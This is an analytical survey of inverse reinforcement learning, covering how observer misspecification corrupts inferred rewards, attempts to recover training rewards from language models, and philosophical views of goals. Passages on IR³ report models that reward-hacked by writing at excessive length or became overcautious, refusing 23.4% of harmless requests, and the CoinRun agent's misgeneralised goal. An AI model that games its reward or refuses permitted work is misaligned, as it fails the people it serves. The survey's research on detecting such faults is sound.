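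Noise does not distinguish the mistaken robot from one that values B. At γ = 0.5, a soft-optimal version of the mistaken robot presses the button it thinks leads to A 62% of the time. That button actually leads to B, so the two robots again behave the same way. At γ = 0.1 both choose B 52.5% of the time, so comparing the two discount rates would give the wrong answer with high confidence. Rewiring the buttons would not separate the robots either if neither noticed, because both would keep pressing the same buttons as before. An experimenter could separate them by showing both robots what the buttons do, because the mistaken robot would then go to A.

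Steinhardt and Evans describe similar cases in people. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. An observer can also be wrong about which actions are possible. If a robot is locked in a room and the observer thinks the door is unlocked, the robot appears to prefer staying there.

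Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a mistaken assumption about planning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The reward falls slightly with each day of delay, so a perfect planner would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice instead discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, so working tomorrow always looks better than working today. One observer assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise, and after six days of delay it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A second observer, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that Alice did not care.

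A model with the wrong reward can also predict well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal but a few errors elsewhere could easily score lower, so choosing the model that best predicts actions may select the wrong reward.

### Errors that a model tolerates

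*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the observer's assumed behavioural model are harmless. An error is harmless if every reward that the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
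|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None; the ranking is generally unknown even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong noise level only |

Any departure from the perfect-optimisation model causes an error. Each possible set of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one class of rewards, so if the system's choices under some reward differ from those the model predicts, the observer puts that reward in the wrong class.

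The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. A summary post, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an epsilon-greedy system, which usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. Suppose the two-room robot takes the better action 90% of the time in both rooms. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model correctly identifies the better actions, but infers that each is better by log 9, or about 2.2, whatever the true difference.

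That can make the ranking wrong. If the robot's reward for leaving B is −10, as in an earlier example, leaving B is a mistake that loses 11.5, while staying in A loses only 0.5. The epsilon-greedy robot makes both mistakes equally often, so the observer concludes that they are equally bad. For a robot that starts in A, the observer would then rate switching rooms at every step above never leaving A, when the true order is the reverse.

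An observer can infer the wrong reward even by confusing the two standard models of noisy choice. Suppose a system chooses between a corridor with one door, which gives a reward of 1, and a hall with ten doors, which each give 0.5, and the process ends after it goes through a door. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the corridor is worth 0.5 and the hall 0.25. But a soft-optimal system also values variety in its choices, which adds log 10 to the value of reaching the hall. It therefore values the corridor at 0.5 and the hall at about 1.4, and chooses the hall 71% of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model would wrongly conclude that the hall has the better reward.

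### Errors in the discount rate and the environment

None of the three standard models tolerates any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. Suppose a system with γ = 0.5 can take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a larger one. It takes the 1 unless the later reward is more than 8. If it takes the 1, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 would infer that the later reward is at most 1.37. Over long delays, a much smaller error has a similar effect. If a system with γ = 0.98 takes a reward of 1 now over one 100 steps away, the later reward could be as high as 7.5, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would put the limit at 2.7.

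The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between crossing a bridge and taking a detour that lowers their reward by 1. If they believe the bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing, they value avoiding a collapse at 50. An observer who knows the true chance is 1%, and assumes the person knows it too, would infer a value of 100.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large such errors can get. Skalse and Abate prove that the error in the inferred reward has no upper bound below 0.5, however small the mistake in the discount rate. This is on the 0 to 1 scale used earlier, where 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The result holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, provided that actions affect where the system goes. They prove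 a matching result for mistakes in the transition probabilities, which applies to models that redistribution leaves unchanged.

The proof uses the earlier result that two rewards can produce the same policy at the system's true discount rate and still be at distance 1 when judged at the observer's rate. The observer sees the same policy in both cases, so it infers the same reward. No reward can be within less than 0.5 of both, so the observer must be badly wrong in at least one case. Judging the result at the system's own rate does not help, because some of the rewards that fit at the observer's rate are opposites at the system's rate.

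These are worst cases, and they rely on rewards with large shaping terms. According to the summary post, the results do not change substantially with assumptions about the true reward or a learner's preference for certain rewards. But they do change substantially if an assumption is strong enough to rule out shaping. For example, if the two-room robot's reward depends only on the room, an observer who assumes γ = 0.49 instead of 0.5 infers a reward of 1.02 in B instead of 1, which is a harmless error.

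Small errors in measuring the policy can also be serious in theory, because two soft-optimal robots with opposite preferences can have nearly identical policies. A robot with a reward of 0.001 in B chooses B 50.0125% of the time, while one with a reward of 0.001 in A chooses B 49.9875% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. They note that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice, so this result is less worrying than the one about discount rates.

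### Putting biases into the model

If simple models are wrong, an observer can try to write down better ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, derive a range of biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

- Replacing the choice of the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality.
- Changing the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. For the last of these, the planner raises each probability to a power n and rescales. With n = 2, a robot whose wheels slip one time in ten thinks it will succeed 98.8% of the time.
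- Changing the rewards can make losses loom larger than gains.
- Replacing the sum of rewards with their maximum gives a planner that cares only about the best moment.
- Changing the discounting gives several kinds of short-sightedness.

They simulated people with these biases, because experimenters cannot choose which biases a real person has or check an inferred reward against the person's true one. Each of their 20 random environments had 10 states and 2 actions, with 64 possible rewards. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour, knew the exact bias, and calculated the probability of each reward.

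Chan and colleagues found that, with enough data, every type of bias except the one about gains and losses had some setting that led to better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour, which they had expected to be the most informative. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a version of the illusion of control with n = 0.1, which makes all outcomes seem almost equally likely. In a driving example, a rational driver behind a slower car merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver reveals the preference by starting to overtake only if they like speed.

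When the observer wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, the result could be worse than making no inference. The mistaken two-room robot shows why. After four actions, the Bayesian observer described earlier had lowered the probability of a reward in A from one in three to 1.5%. If the robot values A but has confused its buttons, the observer would have done better to ignore those actions, and watching more of them would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

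Chan and colleagues also found some evidence that the observer doesn't need an exact description of the bias. Using the right type of bias with roughly the right strength still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. But their observers were given the type, and people usually have several biases at once, some of which psychologists have not yet identified.

### Learning the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias from data. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Noisy rationality cannot explain why people tend to underestimate the time they need rather than overestimate it. Assuming the wrong bias might be worse, for instance if it led us to infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

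To get round the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption still allows the reversed pair, since someone who always maximises R behaves like someone who always minimises −R. They therefore also assume either that the observer already knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their simulated people moved around a grid with good and bad squares, where any move could slip sideways. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some discounted hyperbolically. Of the hyperbolic discounters, naive planners gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while sophisticated planners took a longer and riskier route to avoid the temptation. The observer modelled the planner as a neural network designed to imitate the repeated Bellman updates of a planning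 algorithm. When the rewards for some tasks were known, it trained the network on those tasks, then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until the network reproduced the behaviour. Otherwise it learned the planner and the rewards together, while pushing the planner towards optimality.

Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the errors this introduced were much larger than the benefit. An exact planning algorithm with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers will need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

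An observer could detect the two-room robot's confusion by watching it in tasks where its reward is known. If an engineer could set the reward to 1 in B and the robot then went to A, the observer would learn that the robot had the buttons the wrong way round, and could reinterpret its earlier behaviour. This is practical for a planner that takes its reward as an input. For a trained network, the observer would first have to know what the network was pursuing in some tasks, and a record of the training signal does not establish that.

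More recent work narrows the problem by adding structure. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who attend to some features of a task and neglect others. Neglecting a feature can look like not caring about it, so the robot collects a second set of demonstrations aimed at particular features. It fits both sets with the same reward but separate levels of rationality for each feature. Standard methods would pool the two sets and assume the person paid attention in the same way throughout.

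*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes goals as short computer programs, which can specify subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. It tests each program by running a robot planner and comparing the result with the demonstration. The planner can be imperfect at both choosing the steps and carrying out the movements. The observer can consider a much richer set of goals than a short list would allow, but still assumes the basic form of the planner.

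An observer can also leave the bias unspecified and assume only a limit on the reward lost to it, as Kim and colleagues do. Starting from A with γ = 0.5, the robot that values A but confuses its buttons earns 1, when it could have earned 2. Assuming a shortfall of at most 0.1 therefore rules out the true reward. If the observer allows a shortfall of 1, the true reward remains possible, but so does a reward of 1 in B.

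## What has been recovered from language models?

Language models suit inverse reinforcement learning unusually well. Anyone with a model's weights can give it any prompt and compute the exact probability of each reply, so the observer does not have to estimate the policy from a limited record. Researchers can also train a model on a reward they know, infer a reward from its answers, and compare the two, which is not possible with a human subject such as Harold Zurcher.

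Text generation is also a simple environment. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action as the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The environment then adds that token to the text, with no randomness. Answers have a limited length, so researchers can leave out discounting. Mistakes about the discount rate or the transition probabilities therefore matter much less here.

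Many studies simplify further by treating a whole answer as one action, after which the process ends. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Potential shaping can then only add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. If each token counts as an action, shaping can also move reward between tokens, but the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, so the answer's total reward still changes only by a constant for that prompt. An observer can therefore hope to learn how much better one answer is than another, but not which tokens made it better.

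### The log-ratio formula

When developers train a language model on a reward, they often penalise it for drifting away from a reference model, typically the version from just before this training. Write π₀ for the reference model and π for the model in training. For a prompt x, training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where both sums run over all possible answers y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

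By the same argument as for the soft-optimal policy, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) must be the same for every answer to the prompt at the maximum. Calling it C(x) gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to train models without a separate reward model. The soft-optimal policy's entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model gives every answer the same probability.

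Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a polite one with a reward of 1 and a curt one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the polite answer 20% of the time, and β is 0.5.

1. To find the trained model, multiply each reference probability by exp(reward/β). This gives 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.478 for the polite answer and 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 for the curt one.
2. Rescale these to add up to 1. The trained model gives the polite answer 64.9% of the time and the curt one 35.1%.
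3. To recover the reward, take the log ratios and multiply by β. The polite answer gets 0.5 × log(0.649/0.2) = 0.588 and the curt one gets 0.5 × log(0.351/0.8) = −0.412.

The difference is 1, which is correct. Rewards of 11 and 10 would have produced the same trained model, so an observer cannot tell from the formula whether the reward favoured both answers or neither. For the same reason, the observer cannot use it to compare answers to different prompts. An observer who doesn't know β can still rank answers to the same prompt correctly, because a wrong β scales every difference by the same factor.

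### What breaks the formula

The observer may not have the reference model. Using only the trained model's probabilities, they would estimate the difference in the example as 0.5 × log(0.649/0.351) = 0.31. The estimate would be worse if the reference model had given the polite answer only 5% of the time. Training would have raised this to 28%, but the observer would see a model that usually gives the curt answer and infer a difference of −0.47.

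Using a substitute reference model causes the same kind of error. When the original is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the answers that people preferred. This is a reasonable way to start training, but an observer who used a substitute would add β log(π₀ / substitute) to the inferred reward.

Training may also stop early. If it stopped when the polite answer had reached 40%, the inferred difference would be 0.49. This would affect only the scale of the inferred rewards if training had progressed equally far for every answer, but the model may never have produced some answers during training. Those answers never earned a reward, so their probabilities changed only as a side effect of other updates. A hack that would have scored very highly could therefore look neutral or even bad.

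Most released models have been through several stages of training, and the log ratio adds the stages together. Suppose a developer first rewards politeness with β = 0.5. The developer then takes the result as a new reference model and rewards brevity with β = 0.1. Comparing the final model with the original gives

politeness reward / 0.5 + brevity reward / 0.1,

plus a constant for each prompt. Brevity would look five times as important as politeness, even if the two rewards were the same size. A copy of the model from between the stages would let the observer separate them.

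The formula gives a result for any two models that both assign every answer some probability, with no warning of these problems. The result is always an implicit reward, because maximising it with a penalty for diverging from the first model would produce exactly the second. Whether it matches the reward used in training depends on how the training was done.

### Working from answers alone

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the log ratio without access to either model's probabilities. They mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer.

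A simpler version with two answers shows why this works. Suppose one model gave the polite answer and the other gave the curt one. The probability that the trained model gave the polite answer is

(0.649 × 0.8) / (0.649 × 0.8 + 0.351 × 0.2) = 0.88.

The log odds are 2, the difference in reward divided by β. A network that guesses as well as possible must therefore have learned the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.

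Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using each of five existing reward models in turn as the known training reward. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards, which would be 1 if they ranked all answers in the same order, was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but the detailed results do not support this. Both rewards scored the same answer higher in about 86% of pairs. The top tenth of answers under each reward, where reward hacking is most likely, overlapped by about 91%.

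This is the most direct evidence that the method can at least approximately recover a training reward from a language model. But the experiment was close to the ideal case, with a known original model and a single known reward, and the inferred reward still disagreed with the true one on about one pair in seven.

Beigi and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train new copies of the original model. When GPT-4 compared a copy's answers with those of the model they had studied, it preferred the copy's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. They call this strong evidence that the inferred and true rewards are functionally equivalent.

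Their own comparison with simpler methods weakens that conclusion:

| Model | KL divergence from the studied model | Score under the true reward | Preferred to the studied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before reward training | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the studied model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |

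The last method treats the studied model's answers as better than the original's, without producing a separate reward. It still made a slightly closer copy, so making a similar model is a weaker achievement than recovering its reward. The original model's KL divergence from the studied model was only 0.046 before any reward training, so a value of 0.024 is a reduction of about half.

A separate reward is useful because researchers can split it into features. Beigi and colleagues did this and looked for features that were unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, including ones for needless caveats and restating the same point. In a model that had become too cautious, they found 19 different ones, including stock refusals and hedging phrases. Removing the credit for those 19 features and penalising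 them reduced the cautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have some idea of what the hacking looks like.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same model. They say they need one that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. This is a reasonable aim for finding and repairing faults, but it means the reward they recover is an implicit reward.

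### Rewards for avoiding toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer rewards from models trained to avoid toxic language. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a known toxicity reward. They then used a maximum-margin method to fit a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original.

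The inferred rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues report that this was slightly better than the true training reward. Higher accuracy is useful for detecting toxicity, but a perfect copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes as the original. Accuracy on human labels measures how well a reward predicts human judgements, which may differ from the reward that trained the model.

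The choice of training examples also helped the method a lot, because it had already singled out toxicity as the relevant difference. But the result still depended on the model. When the original reward training had gone badly, the same procedure was only 50% accurate for the smaller model, which is no better than guessing.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved versions classified sentences about equally well but differed in how much they rewarded harmless text and punished toxic text. The researchers suggest that this variety reflects differences in human preferences. But all the versions came from the same model and the same data, so their differences show only that the data did not determine a single reward.

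Training new models on the inferred rewards had mixed results. For the smaller model, training on the original reward had reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced it only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training on the inferred reward reduced it to 22.3%, but such a small change is easy to match.

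### Better predictions from a worse reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) compared inferred rewards directly with the true reward. They trained four small models, the largest with 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It identifies them using either toxicity labels or the inferred reward's own scores.

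They measured how far each inferred reward was from the true one after removing differences in scale and added constants. The distance runs from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for opposite ones. Two unrelated sets of scores that each followed a bell curve would be about 1.41 apart. The table also gives F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Method, applied to Pythia-410M | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
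|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from its own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The two methods with the highest F1 are also the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from the reward's own scores gives the smallest distance, but these figures show the opposite. Some methods did get closer to the true reward than the standard ones, but they used toxicity labels, which an observer of an unfamiliar model might not have.

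The paper also proves that focusing more on failures reduces ambiguity, because fewer rewards satisfy stricter requirements. But the true reward may be among those excluded. If the trained model's answer is only slightly better than the original's, or is worse, requiring a large margin between them pushes the inferred reward away from the true reward.

The new rewards were still useful. Models trained on them produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. A reward can greatly reduce toxicity even if it gets many of the finer comparisons wrong.

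### Measuring the uncertainty

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian method that returns a range of rewards instead of one. They studied models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained either to avoid toxic language or to be helpful. As in the guessing game, their method compares an answer from the trained model with one from the original, so it also estimates the log ratio, but only as a weighted sum of features.

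For helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the original's in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score, which is below 100% because the original model's answer will sometimes be as good or better. In the polite and curt example, an observer who knew the reward exactly would score only 72%, counting ties as half. The trained and original models' actual probabilities would have shown how much room there was for improvement.

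Bou and colleagues divided their data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The range of plausible rewards narrowed each time, which they take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But a narrower range only shows greater confidence. An observer of the robot with the confused buttons would also have become more confident with every step, even as their conclusions became less accurate.

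Bou and colleagues' method also estimates the uncertainty of each answer, which correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual the answer was compared with the training data. They conclude that the method reliably flags unfamiliar text. It probably does, but mainly because they built the reward as a weighted sum of features with a separate uncertainty for each weight, so the total uncertainty grows as the features move away from their averages. The correlation does not show whether the reward is correct for unfamiliar text.

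A more informative test was to train new models on the inferred reward. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward, and their answers stayed fluent. A reward that separates two models' answers can therefore still fail badly when a new model trained on it produces answers that neither of them gave.

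### Models trained only to predict text

Before any reward training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Several papers argue that this training alone gives it a reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding that every model trained this way contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, are the action values of a soft-optimal system, so a reward can be derived from them using the soft Bellman equation.

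The equation gives a reward, but training leaves it partly undetermined. Suppose the logits for two possible next tokens are 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, so next-token training cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the second pair raises the soft value at that point in the text by 10. This is another case of potential shaping, because the calculated reward falls by 10 for the preceding token and rises by 10 for each of the two possible next tokens.

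Over a whole answer these changes cancel. If the soft value at the end is zero, the total reward is

log probability of the answer + soft value of the prompt.

For a given prompt, this reward ranks answers only by how likely the model is to write them. That can be useful, since a model trained on a lot of good reasoning will tend to give bad steps low probability. But a likely answer can also be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

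*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the later stage of training, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning without discounting. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method that adds a temporal-difference term to ordinary next-token training, and reports equal or better performance with more varied answers.

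The equivalence does not reveal a hidden training reward, because fine-tuning in effect gives every example answer the same reward of 1, while the inferred reward varies from token to token. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is limited by the error in the policy. But their proof needs a penalty on the reward, and its assumptions imply that the correct reward is the one that minimises this penalty, whatever the example answers are. The proof therefore gives no assurance about recovering a reward from real examples.

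In their experiments, they fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers and saved a copy of each halfway through. The reward for a token was its log probability under the final model minus its log probability under the halfway copy. They then trained the models further on this reward. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned models 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

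Without the halfway copy, the figures fell to between 40% and 51%. A log probability is never positive, so extra tokens can't raise an answer's total, and the models learned to write short answers. The difference between the two copies' log probabilities is a log ratio with the halfway copy as the reference model. It therefore rewards whatever the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, and training on it pushes the model further in the same direction.

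In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The incorrect digit received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards hardly changed, which suggests that the recovered reward can locate some errors. These experiments show that the recovered reward is useful for training, but they don't show that the model was pursuing it, because there was no true reward to compare it with.

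### Weighing honesty against kindness

An observer can also start with a short list of possible motives. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. For example, a speaker privately gives someone's cake between one and five stars, then has to comment on it. The model assumes that the speaker gives some weight to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing to have a particular balance of the two. It then predicts how often the speaker will choose each of eight remarks, such as "not amazing".

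Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights to the choices of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The weight on information rose when they told a model to be informative and fell when they told it to make the listener feel good. The fitted weights also predicted held-out choices better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, but the predictable response to instructions is good evidence that the method measures something about how the models behave.

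They also applied the method to Qwen and Llama models during preference training. The starting model had a larger and more lasting effect on the weights than the choice of feedback data or training algorithm. The Qwen models put more weight on information than the Llama models did, even when both were trained with the same explicit reward model. This can happen because, under the log-ratio formula, a trained model's probabilities depend on its reference model as well as its reward. The method uses only the trained model, so it describes the behaviour as a whole, including tendencies that the reward did not create.

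### Behaviour on unfamiliar prompts

A reward should be most valuable for predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. Some of these studies test their rewards on new text. Patel and colleagues fitted theirs to text written by language models, then tested them on 10,000 internet comments. The maximum-entropy method that used its own scores to find failures classified 82% correctly, compared with 77% for the standard version. This is evidence that the inferred reward can still be used to identify toxic language in a new setting. It does not show that the trained model would avoid toxic language there, because the model did not write anything in this test.

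Training a new model on the inferred reward doesn't answer that question either. It shows how the new model behaves, but the new model and the original might act alike on familiar prompts and differently on others. Two CoinRun agents could differ in the same way if one had learned to seek the coin and the other to run right.

None of these studies tests whether an inferred reward predicts how the original trained model will behave on a different kind of prompt. A simple test would be to train a model on prompts where two qualities always occur together, such as politeness and brevity, infer a reward from its answers, and then give it prompts where an answer can be polite or brief but not both. If the inferred reward favoured politeness but the model gave brief answers, the reward would have failed to predict the model's behaviour, however well it had matched the earlier answers.

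## Is the inferred reward a fact about the system or a way of describing it?

The log-probability reward lets a maximum-entropy method explain any policy that gives every action some probability, so recovering a reward this way doesn't show that the system has a goal. We can compare a thermostat, which turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, with a chess engine, which searches through possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best position. We can also imagine a lookup table, far too large to build in practice, that lists the engine's move for every position.

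If a fault makes the thermostat choose the wrong setting 1% of the time, the log-probability reward is about −0.01 for the right setting and −4.6 for the wrong one. A reward for keeping the room near the target temperature sounds more like a goal, but the behaviour is equally consistent with both rewards. The table and the engine have the same policy, so a method that uses only the policy must return the same reward for both, even though only the engine compares positions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that when a system doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the system's own.

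### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For a chess computer, the alternative is to take the physical stance and trace the effects of each input through the circuits. *Intentional Systems* describes this as pointless labour, though it would work in principle. On Dennett's view, the engine and the table both want to win, because that assumption predicts both equally well.

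Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess well or badly. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent.

Even if goals depend on what helps an observer, *The intentional stance* argues that they don't exist only for observers with limited abilities. Dennett imagines super-physicists who can predict the closing price on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. He argues that they would still miss an objective pattern in the market if they didn't see that a broker could place the same order with different finger movements or different words, and the market would respond in the same way.

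A real pattern in a system's behaviour may not hold in new conditions. "It wants the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour throughout training, then failed when the coin was moved. One argument in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) is that predicting a system in unfamiliar conditions requires a model that matches how the system produces its behaviour. A defender of Dennett can answer that we should prefer whichever goal predicts best across all conditions, but an observer who has seen only the training levels can't tell which goal that is.

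### Goals as a choice made by the observer

Dennett's method also assumes that the system is rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich objects to this assumption in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* and proposes a version without it. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, also allows for irrational systems, but wants to find out what people prefer so that a machine can help them get it, rather than to predict behaviour as Dennett did. The degenerate pairs of planner and reward predict behaviour perfectly but are useless for helping anyone. Armstrong concludes that a claim about an agent's preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we choose for some purpose.

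A reader called Veedrac accepted that simplicity cannot distinguish a planner and reward from the same pair with both signs reversed, but argued that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who is systematically incompetent at pursuing bad ones. Armstrong replied that the first description seems simpler only because people evolved to understand one another this way. "Thor is angry" also seems simpler than electromagnetism, but it would be much harder to explain to a machine.

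Looking inside a machine supports part of each position. Suppose an engineer opens the two-room robot that plans, and finds a worth of 1 stored for B, a worth of 0 for A, and an instruction to choose the action with the largest total. Another programmer might have stored a cost of −1 for B and 0 for A, with an instruction to choose the smallest total. Either way, it is a fact about the robot that its calculation selects actions that lead to B, and that swapping the two numbers would send it to A. But Armstrong seems right that neither the code nor the behaviour shows whether being in B is good for the robot.

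### Goals as parts of a system

A realist would say that the engine has an internal objective and the table does not, because the engine's scores for positions cause its choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goals objectively in this way. Different mechanisms can implement the same goal, even within one system. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as with a mouse that has learned to find cheese but represents it only as "something yellow".

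To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. But a network's weights determine all its answers, so they must contain whatever it learned. Running each network on examples from both tasks would normally show which task it had learned. The experiment therefore shows only that this information is hard to read from raw weights.

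A realist can also accept the case of the mouse, whose internal objective is yellowness even though we describe it as cheese. A piece of yellow plastic would reveal the difference. It is harder to decide how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or merely to have it. An experimenter can test each of these possibilities but can always ask a finer question, and at some point nothing in the mouse's brain may determine the answer, in which case an objective could be real but vague.

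### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into the comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used on their grid-world policies. An observer starts by considering the two explanations equally likely. After seeing the system's actions,

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

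Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better fit.

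| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes balloon on the way, one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloon on the way, changes of goal allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

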